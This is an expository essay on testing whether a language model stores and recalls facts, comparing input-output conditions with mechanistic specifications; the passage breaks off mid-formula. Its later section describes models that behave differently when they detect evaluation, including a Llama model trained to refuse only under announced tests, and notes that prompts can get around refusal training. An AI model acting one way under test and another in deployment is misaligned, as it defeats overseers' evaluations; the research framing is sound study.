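# When a trained model's stored knowledge is retrieved and used: specifying the conditions by mechanism or by input and output

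## What it means for a model to store, recall and use a fact

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It learns facts as a by-product of predicting the sentences that state them, and can then answer many questions without consulting a document. It also gets many questions wrong, and a wrong answer alone does not show whether the model never learned the fact or stored it but failed to retrieve it.

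*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model may name the club when asked where Oasis first played, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The example is an illustration and isn't tied to a particular model, but other researchers have documented the same pattern in trained models and call it the "reversal curse".

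Both questions concern one fact, which has a subject (Oasis), a relation (venue of first gig) and an object (the Boardwalk). A small Manchester club is hard to guess, so a model that reliably names it almost certainly stores the fact in some form. The model's failure on the second question is therefore probably not due to a missing fact.

A model *stores* a fact when its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted, hold that fact, whether or not a given question elicits it. It *recalls* the fact when it produces it in answer to an input that does not contain it. If the user pastes in a biography of the band and then asks for the club, the model can copy the answer from the biography instead of recalling it. A multiple-choice question that lists Oasis among four bands also does not test recall in this sense, because the model only has to pick one of the answers it is given.

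*Use* is broader than recall. A model uses a stored fact when the fact affects a further inference, choice or action, whether or not the model states it. Suppose someone asks for an afternoon's walk around Manchester for an Oasis fan, and the model includes the Boardwalk's old address because the band played their first gig there. The model has used that fact even if it doesn't explain the stop. Another model might name the club whenever a user asks where the gig was, but leave it off the walk. A model can also sometimes answer correctly without using the stored fact, by guessing or by inferring the answer from other things it has stored.

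### Why the difference matters

A score that only counts right and wrong answers doesn't distinguish these failures, although they need different remedies. Calderon and colleagues argue that if the fact is missing, the developer needs a larger model or wider data in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from raw text. If the model has stored the fact but fails to recall it when asked, as in most of GPT-5.2's errors in their tests, the remedy is to improve recall. This might mean changing post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model responds, or letting the model generate some text before it answers.

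The two remedies partly overlap. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that changing the pretraining data, such as by adding question-and-answer pairs that the model has generated, might also make stored facts easier to recall. More data may therefore help even when the model already stores a fact, but a developer would want data that presents that fact in more ways, rather than data that adds new facts.

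When a developer does not want a model to know something, such as the details of a dangerous procedure, a wrong answer or a refusal can be mistaken for success, because a model that stores the fact but fails to recall it on the tested questions gives the same responses as one that lacks it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, note that removing a piece of knowledge without damaging the rest may require finding the components that hold it. They also warn that finding a component, even one with a proven effect on the answer, does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

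### Two ways of stating when recall succeeds

We can describe the Oasis case by the model's inputs and outputs alone. When a user asks where Oasis first played, the model outputs "the Boardwalk" in most attempts and for most wordings, but it seldom outputs "Oasis" when the user starts from the club. Such a description is an *input-output condition*, a statement of which inputs produce a behaviour and with what probability. It includes the probability because a model usually draws its answers partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong answer on another.

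The other description lists the steps that have to succeed inside the model. For the question about where Oasis first played, a plausible list has four steps. First, the model must form an internal state that represents the band rather than a desert oasis. Second, that state must retrieve from the parameters what the model stores about the band, including the club. Third, the words "first gig" must favour the club over everything else connected with Oasis. Fourth, the result must reach the point where the model writes its next word, strongly enough to outweigh alternatives such as "Wembley". A *mechanistic specification* makes such a list precise by stating which internal variables must take which values, and in what order, for the fact to reach the output.

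The question that starts from the club could fail for at least two reasons. The parameters may contain no link from the Boardwalk to the band, or a link may exist but more famous bands outcompete it. A single failure doesn't show which is the case, though a second question, such as one offering a few candidate bands, might help. Barez and colleagues note more generally that two models with identical outputs can carry out very different computations. They define behavioural study as examining input-output pairs from a finite test set while treating the model as a black box, and mechanistic study as examining the internal computation that connects inputs to outputs.

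### Inside a transformer

Almost all the evidence about mechanism comes from the transformer, the design behind today's main language models. A transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, then picks one, appends it and repeats. Recalling the Boardwalk therefore means giving the first token of that name a high enough probability at the right point in the text, then doing the same for the tokens that complete it.

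*Parameters* are the numbers set during training, which stay fixed while the model answers. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes anew for each input. Storage is in the parameters, while recall happens in the activations. The Oasis case is possible because the parameters are identical for both questions and only the activations differ.

The computation passes through a stack of *layers*, from a handful in toy models to dozens or more in large ones. At each token position the model keeps a running state, a long list of numbers known as the *residual stream*. Each layer reads this state and adds something to it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, the state h after layer ℓ is

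hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁) + Feedforwardₗ(h′ₗ),

where h′ₗ is the state once the attention part of the layer has made its addition. Because every step is an addition, the final state is the initial representation of the token plus the sum of everything that the layers wrote. Researchers can therefore ask how much each component contributed to an answer, although a component's contribution still depends on what earlier ones wrote.

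*Attention heads* move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds to the current position a weighted mixture of what it reads from them. This is how information computed at the word "Oasis" can reach the end of the question, where the model begins its answer.

*Feed-forward layers*, also known as MLP blocks, work on each position separately. They expand the state into a larger set of numbers, apply a nonlinear function, and project the result back down. According to Barez and colleagues, these blocks often retrieve facts, while attention mainly routes and combines information. The division is not strict, because information in a transformer can be in several places at once.

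A *probe* is a small classifier, often a simple logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read a property from the model's activations, such as whether a sentence is true or which band it concerns. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a readable form. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe, which is not part of the model, learned to extract it.

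An *intervention* changes an activation during a run to see how the output changes. A researcher can remove a component's contribution to see whether the behaviour needs it, or replace everything else with reference values to see whether that component is enough. In an interchange test, the researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If moving the state that stands for Oasis into a question about Blur makes the model answer "the Boardwalk", then that state carries something that determines the answer. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the running state to push the output one way, and people use it for control as well as for testing. Even a clean steering result is limited, because the added direction may disturb several things at once and produce its effect by a route the model does not normally use.

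A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few components, known as features, from a set that may number in the millions. It is meant to break activations into parts that a person can name. One feature might respond to British rock bands and another to concert venues. However, Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features, and that a general feature can fail to respond where it should because a narrower one responds instead. In their example, a feature for words that start with S does not respond to "short" when another feature is specific to that word.

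### What "knows" and "encoded" mean from paper to paper

Researchers use different standards for whether a model knows a fact, so anyone comparing their results has to check which standard each study used. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) identifies several. Under the loosest, a model knows a fact if it correctly fills a single blank, as in "The capital of Germany is __". But a model that answers Berlin there may answer Hamburg for "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __". Some researchers therefore require correct answers across paraphrases, and others require the model to get related facts right too. Under this last standard, a model does not count as knowing that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami unless it also places his home in Miami.

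The Oasis model passes the single-blank test, and it passes the paraphrase test if every paraphrase starts from the band. It fails if the test also covers what follows from the fact, because it misses the immediate consequence that the Boardwalk hosted the first Oasis gig. Three careful papers could therefore report three different things about the same model. The standard can even change within a single study. Fierro and colleagues note that work on editing a model's facts usually takes one filled blank as proof that the model knew the old fact, then uses paraphrases to judge the edit.

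Philosophers don't agree on what knowledge is, and Fierro and colleagues adapt five definitions of it to language models. One requires true belief, where believing a statement means also believing everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. This standard is hard for any mind to meet, because the consequences are endless. A more practical version, which they draw from J. L. Austin, covers only relevant consequences and requires only that they probably hold. A third definition also requires justification, and a fourth treats knowledge as basic, with no simpler parts to test for.

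The fifth definition, from Linda Zagzebski, requires that the belief come from intellectual virtue. Fierro and colleagues interpret this as a belief whose cause is aimed only at truth. They suggest that studying a model's internals might help to apply the definition, by distinguishing recall of a fact from a lucky guess. Under this definition, two models could give the same answers while only one of them knows the fact, so the choice of definition already tends to favour specifying the conditions either by mechanism or by input and output. In a survey of 105 people by Fierro and colleagues, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions.

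The meaning of "encoded" also varies. Some researchers apply the word to what they can read from a model's internal states. Calderon and colleagues, who wanted to compare models whose internals they could not inspect, define it by behaviour. They cut a Wikipedia passage just before the answer and have the model either complete the sentence or answer a question that replaces it. The model *encodes* the fact if more than half of its gradable answers to at least one of these two prompts are correct. It *knows* the fact if it meets the same threshold on each of four separate questions, two in each direction.

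The gap between "at least one" and "all four" is deliberate. As a result, a model that always names the Boardwalk, and fails only when the question starts from the club, encodes the fact but does not know it. This puts it in the same class as a model that can produce the answer only when given the Wikipedia passage.

Neither approach measures storage directly. A probe may find information that the model never uses. A model may complete a passage by guessing or inference, so Calderon and colleagues screened out guessable facts and, in this part of the test, did not let the models reason before answering. They concede that the opposite error is also possible, since a model may store a fact that neither of their prompts elicits.

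## Specifying the conditions by inputs and outputs

Input-output conditions concern what a model would do, even with inputs it never receives. Philosophers call a property defined this way a *disposition*, and their usual example is fragility. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if someone struck it. Similarly, a model can be disposed to answer "the Boardwalk" when a user asks where Oasis first played, even if no user ever asks.

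Philosophers worked out the main difficulties with such claims long before language models existed, mostly using examples of glasses and electrical wires. Their counterexamples carry over well to models because they distinguish between having a disposition and giving the response that normally goes with it, which are easy to confuse when testing a model.

### The simple conditional analysis and its counterexamples

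The obvious way to define a disposition is with a conditional. According to the *simple conditional analysis*, an object x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s at t. Lewis (1997) states this version in *Finkish Dispositions* in order to reject it. Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed the analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006). If s is a question and r an answer, the condition refers only to inputs and outputs, not to anything inside the model. Three kinds of case pose problems for this analysis.

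A *fink* adds or removes the disposition at the moment of testing. C. B. Martin, whose refutation Lewis accepts, imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, so the analysis wrongly counts it as live before anything touches it. A reverse device makes a live wire dead at the first touch, so the analysis wrongly counts that wire as dead beforehand. Lewis points out that a fast circuit-breaker does much the same thing as the reverse device.

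A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it answers, so a fink would have to come from the system around it. Suppose a company's service detects questions about music and briefly trains the model on the relevant Wikipedia pages before it answers. The model does not store the Oasis fact, but it would answer correctly if asked, because the question would trigger the training. In the reverse case, the service detects questions about explosives and swaps in a copy of the model from which engineers have removed knowledge of the subject.

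A *mask* blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. Johnston and Bird described a glass that is still fragile but would survive a blow because of its protective packing. *Teleological Dispositions* retells another of Bird's examples, in which someone swallows poison and then takes an antidote. The antidote prevents the death, although the poison is still disposed to kill.

A model trained to refuse is an illustrative counterpart. Its parameters may store every step of a dangerous synthesis, yet the model refuses a user who asks for them. The claim that it would give the steps if asked in that way is false, even though a differently worded request might get the model to give them.

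A *mimic* produces the response without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile but would break if struck, because a character called the Hater of Styrofoam would hear the distinctive sound and tear the dish apart.

A lucky guess is the simplest thing that can look like recall. A model that stores nothing about Oasis's first gig will pick the right club from a list of four about a quarter of the time. Asking five such questions makes luck an unlikely explanation, because the chance of guessing all five correctly is only 1 in 1,024. But a model can also consistently infer an answer it doesn't store. If it stores only that Oasis come from Manchester, it may name Manchester as the city of their first gig every time, because bands usually start out at home. To detect this inference, a tester needs to ask about a band that first played somewhere else.

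### Repairing the conditional

One response is to state the stimulus more fully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, and deny that it is disposed to break when struck. On this view, the refusing model is not disposed to give the steps in answer to a plain request, though it may well be disposed to give them in answer to some other request.

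It seems good practice to list inputs and likely outputs instead of loosely claiming that the model "knows" something. The list has to be specific, because no observation could count against a condition like "asked in any way that nothing interferes with".

Lewis instead defines a disposition through its *causal basis*. On his reformed analysis, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s when x has some intrinsic property B (the causal basis) such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r. This handles finks, because the live wire attached to the reverse device has free electrons and would conduct if it kept the property that lets it do so. For a language model, B would be some property of the parameters. Lewis's analysis leaves open which one, but it is no longer purely about inputs and outputs.

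Masks and mimics are still a problem. The packed glass, whose fragility is masked, keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow but doesn't break. To exclude mimics, Lewis suggests that a fragile thing must break by a direct and standard process, one that does not involve the Hater of Styrofoam. This makes the condition depend even more on the mechanism. Anyone who wants to exclude the model that infers Manchester from the band's home town would similarly have to specify which process counts as recalling the venue. *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) reformulates the analysis to avoid masks as well. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, finds that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily and proposes using causal models instead.

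It also matters what counts as part of the object. Lewis holds that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. A glass that a sorcerer stands ready to save with a spell is still as fragile as the others from the same production line. By this principle, two copies of a model with the same parameters have the same dispositions, even if a company runs one of them behind a filter that deletes certain answers.

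In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. They argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, much as a battery, a wire and a socket can together light a bulb that none of them could light alone. They also argue that no system can be its own fink. If a system always prevents its own response, either it lacks the disposition or someone has drawn its boundary in the wrong place.

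A trained refusal looks like such a case, because it comes from the same parameters that hold the fact. By this argument, a model that always refuses a plain request is not disposed to answer it. Lewis would probably ask instead whether the parameters have some property that would lead to the answer if the refusal were absent. On both views, the model can still be disposed to answer a different wording, so a tester can avoid much of the dispute by naming the exact system and input.

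### What a model can do if it "tries"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, turn the philosophers' conditional into a procedure for testing models. They identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions: the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, the method for choosing tokens from the scores, and any filter on the output. On this account, a perfect filter masks the model's ability but does not remove it.

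According to Harding and Sharadin, most people who test models assume that a model can do a task if it succeeds reliably under *some* background conditions. This standard allows for masks, because the model only has to succeed in one set of conditions without the mask, but it doesn't rule out mimics, where a model succeeds without having the ability. In their running example, Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by wear, which happens to match. Neither would show that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding.

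They therefore add a condition. A model M can do φ if and only if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across questions: if M's output is best explained by its being directed at doing φ, then M succeeds at φ. They say M is "trying" when its output is best explained this way, but they use the word for convenience and don't mean that M has will or intention.

Their behavioural test for trying has two parts:

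- The output changes when the tester makes a change to the input that matters for φ.
- The output stays the same when the tester makes a change that doesn't matter for φ.

If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model told to say 57 fails the first part of this test. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, because rewording the question will usually change its answer. A model can pass this test of trying and still get the sums wrong, for example if it answers 58 to every wording of 23 + 34 and 59 to every wording of 24 + 34.

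The full procedure is to write many questions, run them under several sets of background conditions, discard every output that fails the test for trying, and look for a set of conditions under which the remaining outputs are reliably correct. Harding and Sharadin warn against strong conclusions when few outputs remain.

To apply this to the Oasis fact, a tester would ask where Oasis first played, reword the question, and then substitute Blur. The answer should stay the same when the question is reworded but change with the band. Harding and Sharadin treat memorised answers as coincidental when the ability in question is reasoning, so their account needs adjusting for recall. They cite Kıcıman and colleagues, who found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. In a test of recall, the tester wants an answer from memory, and a correct inference from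 the band's home town is the coincidence.

The behavioural test also has two gaps when the ability is recall. First, a model that answers "I don't know" to every question about first gigs and a model that refuses every such question both fail the first part of the test. The procedure discards their outputs, although the first model may lack the facts and the second may be withholding them. Second, the test would pass a model that copies its answers from a table of bands and venues in the prompt, because those answers would change with the band and stay the same when the question is reworded. The tester has to exclude such prompts separately.

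The account is more helpful in explaining why elicitation works. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting solved examples in a prompt makes a model more likely to try the task, whereas having it write out its reasoning first makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. They also think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards outputs people prefer, mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful and leaves the underlying ability intact. As evidence they note that a little further training undoes its effects and that suitable prompts get around it.

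Harding and Sharadin concede a difficulty. If this training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the model had lost the ability. They mention a possible amendment, on which the model has the ability only if some other action that would bring about the harmful one is practically available to it.

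They also concede that a behavioural test can't distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions, and that investigating what best explains an output may require intervening on the model's internal representations. So the account starts with inputs and outputs but may not rely on them alone.

### Measuring how success depends on the question

Harding and Sharadin's procedure ends in a yes or a no. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, want a curve. They propose to measure a disposition by estimating

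p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v given the properties π of the context and the properties θ of the system. The tester holds the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability of v changes. An engineer measures fragility in the same way, by finding how much force breaks the glass.

They contrast this with the usual practice of reporting an average score, which they compare to measuring the temperature of tea with a random collection of indicators. Someone tests the tea with a few tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a hand or two, gets a reaction from five out of eight, and reports the temperature as 62.5 per cent. This figure tends to rise with the temperature, but it depends on which indicators were used and gives no way to predict what a hotter drink would do.

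Their alternative has four steps. The tester first specifies the system, since a bare model is a different system from a product with filters and search tools. The tester then hypothesises which features of the context affect the behaviour, puts those features on a scale without looking at the system's results, and finally maps them to the probability of success. In their arithmetic example, the features are the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying.

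For the Oasis fact, a tester might vary candidate conditions such as how many training documents mention the band and the club together, whether the question starts from the band or the club, and how many better-known facts compete with this one. Calderon and colleagues already varied the second by asking about each fact in both directions.

Voudouris and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of disposition that a wrong answer can conceal. A *capability* varies with how demanding the task is, and a *propensity* varies with incentives in the context, such as signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. A model that fails on obscure bands but succeeds on famous ones has a limited capability. If a model gives the steps of a procedure to a user who claims a good reason but refuses another user, its propensity has changed while the task's demands are much the same. Varying both kinds of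 feature should help distinguish failed recall from refusal, which Harding and Sharadin's test for trying cannot do by itself.

The requirement to measure the features independently is aimed at item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that system j answers item i correctly is

p = exp(θⱼ − bᵢ) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − bᵢ)),

where θⱼ is the system's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. When ability and difficulty are equal, the probability is one half. The trouble is that researchers usually estimate both numbers from the same table of right and wrong answers. An item then counts as difficult because systems failed it, which doesn't explain why they failed. Two questions could come out equally difficult although few models store the first fact and nearly all of them store the second but rarely retrieve it. The estimates also change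 when someone adds other systems to the comparison, and a model's ability to recall a fact can't depend on which other models were tested.

Voudouris and colleagues claim that measuring a disposition is logically independent of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Something in the system must, together with the context, cause the behaviour, but the tester only needs evidence that this causal relation exists. The tester can find the difficulty at which a model starts to fail without knowing why it fails there. Barack and Jaegle give a related reason for defining such properties without reference to mechanism. Two people with quite different brains may be equally good at a task, but a definition that mentioned the mechanism would imply that they have different abilities.

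The claim of independence holds for measurement, since people measured the strength of materials before anyone understood atomic bonds. But choosing what to vary may sometimes require a theory of mechanism. The best example Voudouris and colleagues give of a well-grounded difficulty scale comes from research on human memory. People find it harder to remember a list when the distracting items are the same as the items to be remembered but in a different order, and psychologists can link that difficulty to specific processes in working memory. Researchers found this effect without examining anyone's brain, but the theory that predicted it was about internal processes. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no mature theories yet about which features of a context matter, and they regard finding them as the central task.

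Specifying the conditions by inputs and outputs is most important for knowledge that nobody can safely test. One proposal is to measure a model on harmless tasks with the same structure as the dangerous ones and extrapolate, as engineers estimate the strength of a beam without breaking it. For example, recall of harmless chemical procedures might be used to estimate recall of a dangerous one of similar length and rarity. This estimate would fail if the developer had removed the dangerous documents from the training data, because the two kinds of procedure would then differ in a feature that the extrapolation left out.

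### Verbatim text as an exact case

Reproducing a passage word for word is the cleanest example of an input-output condition, because success needs no judgement. The output either matches the passage or doesn't. Suppose that a tester gives a model the opening of a passage from its training data and lets it continue, with each token drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. Let q be the probability that one attempt reproduces the rest of the passage exactly. If the rest has k tokens, then

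q = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each factor is the probability of the correct token given everything before it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The passage is therefore *extractable* in n samples with probability p when

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

With q = 0.001 and p = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 2,301.4, so the tester needs 2,302 attempts. For an even chance of seeing the passage, the tester needs 693. If the tester stops after 100, there is about a 90% chance that the passage won't have appeared, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model can't produce it.

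Whether a passage counts as extractable depends on the n and p that someone chooses, while q describes the model under a given opening and sampling method. It is a value of p(v | π, θ), where π includes both the opening and the sampling method. If the service reveals token probabilities, the tester can calculate q directly. Otherwise the tester has to estimate it from repeated attempts, and failures are weak evidence when q is small. At 95 per cent confidence, a thousand failures in a row are compatible with a q of up to about 0.003.

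A positive q is not enough to show that the model stores the passage. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce any given 20-token passage about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts. Every passage is therefore extractable from UNIFORM if n is large enough, although it stores none of them. A model may also give a high q to a list of the numbers from one to a hundred, or to a legal notice written in stock phrases, because such text is easy to predict. It is more informative to compare the passage's q with that of passages of the same kind that the model never saw in training.

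The sampling method can matter more than the number of attempts. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.87, the whole continuation has a q of about 0.001, and random sampling reproduces it about once in a thousand attempts. Always taking the most probable token reproduces it on the first attempt, because every correct token is also the most probable one. Another continuation could have the same q because the model gives 49 of its tokens probabilities near 1 and the remaining token a probability of 0.001. Always taking the most probable token will never produce this continuation, because a different token is much more probable at that one point. The tester could get past that point by supplying the correct token. Two passages with the same q can thus respond differently to the same change in conditions, so a full input-output condition would have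 to include the opening and the sampling method along with the probability.

### What finite tests leave open

All these methods draw conclusions about untested inputs from results on tested ones. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on that kind of inference. The theorem concerns tests of whether a model is aligned, meaning that its behaviour follows the intended norms, but the argument applies equally to tests of knowledge. It makes three assumptions:

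- The tester observes behaviour on only a finite set of interactions.
- The models under consideration may respond to signals that correlate with being tested.
- At least two of these models behave identically throughout the tested set and differently somewhere outside it.

Therefore, no test on that set can distinguish those two models. The probability of any record of the test is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the model's outputs. These probabilities are the same for both models, so every possible record, and any verdict based on it, has the same probability under both.

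One such model might lack a dangerous fact, while another stores it but does not output it whenever the prompt looks like a test. Both answer "I don't know" to every test question. The theorem also covers models with no hidden policy whose outputs depend on some feature that all the test questions happen to share.

The conclusion nearly restates the third assumption, so how much the theorem matters in practice depends on how easily such pairs arise. Santos-Grueiro gives a toy example in which an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, guardrails mark the safe bridge. One policy always avoids the lava, and another avoids it only when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a risky short cut. Over 100,000 simulated runs each on the test layouts, the first policy failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. When guardrails appeared in only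 half the layouts, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.381 per cent.

Voudouris and colleagues' approach contains the natural reply. An engineer with a theory that force determines whether glass breaks can check it over a range of forces and extrapolate, without striking every pane with every possible force. The theorem allows this, because it applies only where nothing constrains how behaviour outside the tested set relates to behaviour inside it, and a well-supported theory is such a constraint. Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. A tester who suspected that guardrails mattered would have removed them from a few layouts and exposed the second policy almost at once.

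The reply works only if someone thinks of the guardrails, and Santos-Grueiro's second experiment suggests that it is easy to pick the wrong variable. He trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to output a "refuse" label when its opening instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. With the instructions used in training, the model gave the intended label every time, even for user prompts it had not seen. When he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, half of which were meant to signal evaluation and half deployment.

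In two thirds of these cases the model produced no valid label. Santos-Grueiro attributes part of the remaining error to uncertainty about which policy to select, since 47.8 per cent of the valid labels were correct. But 959 of the 960 valid labels were refusals. A model that always refused, without distinguishing the two situations, would get about the same score, because roughly half of these cases called for refusal. The training data also contained extra evaluation examples, which may have made the model more likely to refuse.

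In either case, a tester who assumed that the model responded to the meaning of its instructions would have predicted its behaviour badly, and varying the wording would have revealed the mistake. This supports systematic variation. It is also a reason not to extrapolate confidently, because the prediction failed even though the model was small and its maker knew exactly what he had trained it to do.

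Making tests resemble ordinary use gives some protection even without a theory of the relevant features. Santos-Grueiro shows that if V is the largest difference between the probabilities of any outcome under testing and under deployment, then

V ≤ √(2I),

where I measures how much the model's input reveals about which of the two situations it is in, and the two situations are equally likely. If the input reveals 0.005 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), no outcome can differ in probability by more than ten percentage points. If it reveals nothing, behaviour can't differ on average at all. But I covers everything in the input, including the questions themselves, so an ordinary difference between test questions and users' questions also weakens the guarantee. An average is also little comfort when the concern is a dangerous fact, since the person trying to extract it will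 choose unusual inputs on purpose.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that restoring verifiability would require information beyond inputs and outputs, such as evidence from the model's internal states. He adds that linking an internal feature to robust behaviour, rather than behaviour that holds only under test conditions, is an open problem.

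## Specifying the conditions by internal mechanism

Evidence from a model's internal states helps only if someone specifies which states matter and how they combine. In one sense, a model's parameters completely describe its mechanism, because anyone who has them can calculate every activation for every input. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that this description doesn't explain the principles behind the behaviour. It would include every number involved in recalling the Boardwalk without showing why the model recalls the club from the band but not the band from the club.

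A useful specification describes a procedure that a person could follow and connects each step to something in the network. It is easier to understand than these numbers and, unlike a list of inputs and outputs, describes the mechanism.

### What a mechanistic specification contains

The first part is a *high-level causal model*, a small set of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. For questions about countries, the variables might be just the country C, the relation R and the answer A, with a rule that gives A = Paris when C = France and R = capital.

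The second part is a mapping from these variables to parts of the network. It might assign C to the residual stream at the country's name after the tenth layer, and state which activations there count as "France" and which as "Germany". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls these two parts the "what" and the "where" of an explanation. It also requires the mapping to be consistent. Running the network forward from the country and relation and then translating the resulting activations into an answer must give the same result as translating first and then applying the rule.

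The third part is evidence, from interventions, that changing the mapped activations has the effects the causal model predicts. Without this evidence, the causal model could describe a plausible way to answer the question that is unrelated to how the network answers it.

Together, these parts turn "the model can recall the capital of France" into a condition on internal variables. C must equal France, R must equal capital, and the answer must reach the output. When recall fails, the researcher can look for the variable with the wrong value and correct it. If setting C = France restores "Paris", the later steps can work, and the model probably failed to identify the country.

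Input-output conditions fit into the same framework, because Geiger and colleagues treat a behavioural test as a causal model with only two variables, the input and the output. A mechanistic specification adds variables between them, and each addition is a further claim that an experiment could refute.

### Interchange interventions

The standard experiment for checking such claims is the *interchange intervention*. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain part of a network carries the country. The test has five steps:

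1. Run the network on a *base* input, "The capital of France is", and record the output, "Paris".
2. Run it on a *source* input, "The capital of Germany is", and save the activations in the part that supposedly carries the country.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite that part with the saved activations and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Make the same change in the causal model, by keeping the base's relation and setting C to Germany. The model predicts "Berlin".
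5. Check whether the network also outputs "Berlin".

Researchers repeat this over many pairs of inputs and report the proportion that agree, known as *interchange intervention accuracy* or IIA. For N pairs,

IIA = (number of pairs where the network's output matches the causal model's prediction) / N.

With two countries there are four ordered pairs of base and source, counting those that use the same prompt twice. If the copied part carries the country, the network matches all four predictions and the IIA is 100%. If the part carries nothing relevant, the network keeps giving the base's answer. That answer is still right for the two pairs in which both prompts name the same country, so a completely wrong mapping scores 50%.

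There is a further problem. If the copied part carries the finished answer, "Berlin", instead of the country, the IIA is again 100%. Prompts about capitals alone can't separate these two possibilities, so the researcher needs a second relation. Let the base be "The capital of France is" and the source "The language of Germany is". Now each hypothesis about the copied part predicts a different output:

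| What the copied part carries | Output for the base prompt |
|---|---|
| The country | Berlin |
| The relation | French |
| The finished answer | German |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Paris |

Two countries and two relations make four prompts and 16 ordered pairs. If we test whether a part of the model holds the country, a part that carries the finished answer now scores only 50%, as does a part that carries nothing. Both wrong mappings score zero on the four pairs where the country and the relation both differ. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which pairs it covers and what a wrong mapping would have scored on them.

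A network can give the correct output for every input and still fail an interchange intervention test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a toy network that gives the correct output for all four combinations of two truth values, so testing inputs and outputs alone would not distinguish it from its proposed causal model. The causal model has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs to test, which makes 32 interventions. The network's output differed from the causal model's on six of them, for an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 26/32, or 81.25%.

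*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats an IIA of 100% as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate, with the score giving the degree of approximation. An approximate match may be good enough for many purposes, but the average doesn't show where the failures are, which someone needs to know to predict whether the model will recall a particular fact. An IIA of 90% could mean that the specification is slightly wrong for every country, or that it is right for nine countries and useless for the tenth.

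A low score also doesn't refute the causal model by itself, because the mapping may be wrong. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that behaves perfectly but fails interchange interventions under one mapping. Another mapping might succeed, since networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also encode other information.

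For example, a state might consist of two numbers, with the country depending on their sum and the relation on their difference. If the base state is (4, 2) and the source state is (1, 3), copying either number from the source into the base would change both the sum and the difference. To change only the country, the researcher needs the state (3, 1), which has the source's sum, 4, and the base's difference, 2.

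The general formula, which Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, is

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source,

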